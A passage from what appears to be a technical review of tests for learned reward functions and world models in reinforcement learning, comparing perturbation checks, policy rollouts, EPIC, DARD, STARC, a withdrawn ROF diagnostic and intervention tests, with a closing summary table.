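In the one-state problem, a one-time change replaces one visit with another, so the sum is 2. The predicted lead is 0.01, so any error below 0.005 is safe. In the two-state example, the plans share no visits, so the sum is 200. The approximate lead is 0.2, so any error below 0.001 is safe, the same limit as under the simpler test.

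Both comparisons assume that the model's transitions are correct. The sharper one also needs the visit counts, which are hard to calculate in a large model. The designer can instead perturb the reward within its possible error, solve the model again and see whether the policy changes. If each of the two approximate rewards, 0.994 and 0.996, receives an independent random change between −0.006 and +0.006, staying is the better choice in about 35% of trials.

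Independent random changes to the reward can miss the errors that matter most over a long horizon. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 visits a new state at every step. Random changes of up to ε mostly cancel, so they typically shift the return by about 4ε, while an error of ε in the same direction at every step shifts it by 100ε. Compression tends to produce consistent errors like this because states in a block share one number and states in a reduced-rank model share weights. A check is therefore better if it includes changes that raise the reward everywhere along one plan and lower it along another.

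A change in the optimal policy may have little effect on the return, so the designer should also calculate each policy's return under each perturbed reward. In the two-state example, the wrong choice reduces the return by at most about 1%, which may be acceptable.

The most direct check is to run the old and new policies in the original environment and compare their true returns. In the example with A, B and C, the old policy chooses A and B equally often and earns 1.5 on average. The new policy earns 0, although the model predicts 4.95. When the model predicts an improvement but the true return falls, the comparison reveals the problem even if nobody knows the best policy.

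One way to check an approximate reward is to train a policy on it and observe what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the "rollout method" and point out two weaknesses. The policy may behave badly because of poor training rather than a bad reward, and it may behave well even though the reward is wrong. For example, suppose the approximate reward correctly ranks the best of three goals but swaps the other two. The agent still goes to the best goal, but if that goal later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to the worst one.

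When trials in the real environment are too expensive or dangerous, a finer model can replace it for the check. Splitting x and y back into two states is enough to show that going left earns 9 in one and 0 in the other. The check is only as reliable as the finer model, which may contain errors from the same data.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Another approach is to compare the two reward functions directly, after removing differences that can't affect the policy. Gleave and colleagues introduced the first such distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which has two steps.

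The first step removes potential shaping. For a transition from s to s′ with action a, it replaces the reward with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, X′) − R(s, U, X′) − γR(X, U, X′)]

Here X and X′ are independent random states, U is a random action, and E averages over them. Shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by the potential of s, and subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels this. The term for leaving s′ cancels the part of the shaping that depends on s′, and the last term removes any constant.

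The second step measures the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 if the adjusted rewards differ only in scale and 1 if they are exactly opposed.

In the two-state example, the reward depends only on where the agent arrives. If both states are equally likely in the averages, the adjusted true rewards are +0.005 for A and −0.005 for B, and the adjusted approximate rewards are −0.001 and +0.001. The correlation is −1, so the EPIC distance is 1, the largest possible, even though no reward is wrong by more than 0.006. For the shaped reward with an error of 49.5, the distance is 0.

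Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most

16K‖R‖₂ × distance/(1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K must be large enough that no transition is more than K times as likely at any step under either optimal policy as in the coverage distribution. Even with K = 1 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.01 allows a regret of 16‖R‖₂, so the bound is reassuring only for very small distances. There can be no matching lower bound that holds in every environment. If actions have no effect on what happens next and every policy earns the same, regret is zero however much the rewards differ.

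The condition on K matters in practice. In the maze, the researchers built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one distant state, where it is higher than the reward at the real goal. They measured EPIC distances over transitions from a random agent, an expert, and a mixture of the two.

| Reward | Distance, random agent | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
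|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage is by far the worst of the three rewards, but it appears to be the best when judged by either the random agent or the expert alone. Only the mixture visits the distant state often enough to reveal this. The data-weighted average missed the problem with C in the same way.

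#### Using a transition model

EPIC combines states at random, so it evaluates rewards for transitions that can't happen, such as a household robot jumping across a room. A learned reward may give these transitions arbitrary values because its training data didn't include them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a transition model to choose the next states in the adjustment, so that most of the transitions it evaluates are possible or nearly so. DARD then compares the adjusted rewards in the same way as EPIC.

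In a task where an agent steers between bouncing balls, a reward learned from labels led to a return of 12.0, as did the shaped true reward that supplied the labels. The learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, which wrongly suggests a very poor fit, while its DARD distance was 0.03.

On a robot-arm task, EPIC rated a reward learned from preferences as slightly closer to the true reward than one learned from labels, although the first gave a return of 33 and the second 82. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances were close, at 0.064 and 0.050 respectively. A small difference in distance can therefore accompany a large difference in return.

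DARD has no proven regret bound. Wulfe and colleagues found it unsuitable when all the transitions available from a state have nearly equal rewards, as with a robot that moves a tiny distance at each step. The adjustment then removes most of the real reward and leaves mainly noise. Errors in the transition model can also make two rewards look closer than they are.

#### Guarantees in both directions

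Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. The calculation has three steps:

1. Adjust each reward to remove potential shaping and any redistribution of reward among an action's possible next states.
2. Divide the result by its size, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One way to carry out the first step is to pick any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and replace the reward with

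E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

where V is the value under that policy. This is the amount by which action a beats the policy's usual behaviour in s. The angle that Karwowski and colleagues measured between projected rewards follows the same idea, and Skalse and colleagues note that an angle can serve as the distance in the third step.

In finite MDPs, the STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies identically. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on the most true return that can be lost by switching to a policy that the approximate reward ranks at least as high. Each bound is a constant times the distance times the difference in true return between the best and worst policies. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

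EPIC lacks these properties because its bound depends on the size of the reward instead of the range of returns. In the two-state example, rewards are about 1 and returns about 100, but the returns of the best and worst policies differ by only 1. Choosing the wrong action loses that entire range, and the STARC distance is as large as it can be, though the loss is only 1% of the total return. A designer who cares about absolute losses has to multiply the relative loss by the range. The constant in the upper bound also depends on the environment and may be large, so a small distance doesn't by itself give a useful bound on regret.

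Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards generated in random MDPs with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. These correlations also depended on the formulas used for size and distance. One change raised STARC's correlation to 0.87, while another lowered an EPIC variant's correlation to 0.05.

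In a continuous robot-arm task, the distance had to be estimated from samples. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90 because sampling noise always adds to it. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. This order was right, but no one could have told from the estimates that the shaped reward was harmless.

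### Diagnostics without a trial run

All of these distances require a reference reward. *Predicting Closed-Loop Performance of Latent World Models* (Smolyanskiy, July 2026) reports a diagnostic that needs only the trained model and its recorded data. The study took successive versions of a world model from one training run in LunarLander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft, and compared 40 measurements with the returns of a planner that used each version. The best single predictor of those returns was the Reward Observability Fraction (ROF), which measures how much the reward predictor depends on what observations can reveal.

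The ROF calculation starts with the direction in the model's internal state that changes the predicted reward fastest. It splits this direction into a part that would affect the next 25 observations and a part that would affect none of them. ROF is the squared length of the first part divided by the squared length of the whole direction.

In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, a revised version of the same paper, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) withdraw the claim that ROF predicts performance. The original result did not hold when tested on more training runs. The correlation between ROF and return ranged from −0.71 to +0.79 across runs. With the same data and settings, one run ended with a mean return of −32 on one graphics card and +158 on another.

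ROF also depends on the units of the model's internal state. If the state has two coordinates, observations reveal only the first, and the predicted reward is the sum of both coordinates, ROF is 0.5. Measuring the first coordinate in units a third as large lowers ROF to 0.1 without changing the model's predictions. Smolyanskiy and Shock therefore recalculated ROF in a form that doesn't depend on units. Its correlation with return was positive in 20 of 22 LunarLander runs, but they noticed this afterwards and have not tested the new form as a predictor.

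They also tested 108 possible replacements, four summaries of each of 27 measurements. On 17 runs, the best had an absolute correlation of 0.82, no higher than one would expect by chance from so many attempts. On 12 new runs, this fell to 0.17 or less.

Smolyanskiy and Shock suggest that such measurements may fail because they use recorded states, while the collapse occurs over hundreds of steps that the planner chooses. For a crash, whose true reward is −100, the reward predictor gave about −80 when the model had observed the crash, but only −7 to −10 when the model had to imagine it 25 steps ahead. This error appeared in both good and bad runs, so it doesn't explain which ones collapsed, but a reconstruction test on observed states would have missed most of it.

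They conclude that one has to test the planner in the game itself. Returns in such tests typically varied by 80 to 120 between episodes, so an average over 20 episodes is uncertain by about 18 to 27. Picking the best of many policies also biases the estimate upward. The policy they selected averaged 217 on the episodes used to choose it and 190 on 100 new ones.

### Testing the effects of actions

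An intervention test asks whether a model correctly predicts what a change of action does. Vakalis runs the same short action sequences in the environment and in the model, from the same starting states, and applies three checks in order:

1. A formula can recover the task variable from the model's internal state.
2. The same formula can detect the real effects of the actions, using states that the environment actually reached.
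3. The effects that the model predicts match the real ones.

Running the checks in this order distinguishes information the model never stored from information it stored but updates wrongly. If either of the first two checks fails, the result of the third has no clear meaning.

The three LeWorldModel copies that predicted speed less accurately than an assumption of no effect had passed the first two checks. The overall change in their internal state pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. But the part of that change that the formula uses to estimate speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A general measure of prediction error would have looked good because most of the change was correct.

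In a second task, spinning an object with a finger, only one of three copies did worse than assuming no effect. The result therefore applies to a particular model, task and set of actions, and the test needs repeating when any of them changes.

Vakalis also tested a common warning sign, disagreement among separately trained models. Among the PreJEPA models, disagreement tracked prediction error fairly well for actions similar to those of a trained policy (rank correlation 0.68) but not for random actions (0.03). This warning sign may therefore fail when optimisation leads the agent to unfamiliar behaviour.

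The paper includes a bound that splits the prediction error into what the model failed to store, what it updated wrongly and what the approximation left out. Vakalis states that no term in the bound controls policy discontinuity or the planner's action margin, so the bound doesn't guarantee a good return. A model can pass all three checks and still lead the planner to the wrong action when two actions have nearly equal value. An intervention test therefore needs to be combined with a test of the action gaps or a trial of the policy.

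| Test | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, data-weighted average | Original reward on the data | Errors in common states | Large errors in rare states |
| Reconstruction, maximum | Original reward in every state | The largest reward error anywhere | Transition errors; whether the error affects the policy |
| Reconstruction, new policy's visits | The new policy and the original reward along its path | Overrated states that the agent seeks out | Underrated states that it avoids; errors after the next optimisation |
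| Action gaps against error margin | Action values and a limit on the reward error | Decisions that the error could reverse | Transition errors; the size of the loss |
| Perturbing and solving again | A limit on the error and repeated planning | Policies that change under the errors tried | Error patterns that nobody tried |
| Running old and new policies | The environment, or a finer model, and the true reward | Actual gains and losses | Failures in other conditions; the cause of a bad result |
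| EPIC | A reference reward and broad coverage | Reward differences that shaping and scale can't explain | Errors outside the coverage; it also penalises errors on impossible transitions |
| DARD | A reference reward and a transition model | The same differences, mostly on possible transitions | Errors hidden by a bad transition model; no regret bound |
| STARC | A reference reward and the transitions, or samples of them | Differences in how two rewards rank policies | The absolute size of the loss; small distances when estimates are noisy |
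| ROF | The trained model and recorded data | Dependence of the predicted reward on unobservable directions | Collapse of the planner's performance |
| Intervention test | Matched trials in the environment and the model | Wrong predictions of what actions change | Policy jumps when action gaps are small |
| Disagreement among models | Several separately trained models | Some prediction errors near the training data | Errors that the models share; many errors in unfamiliar situations |
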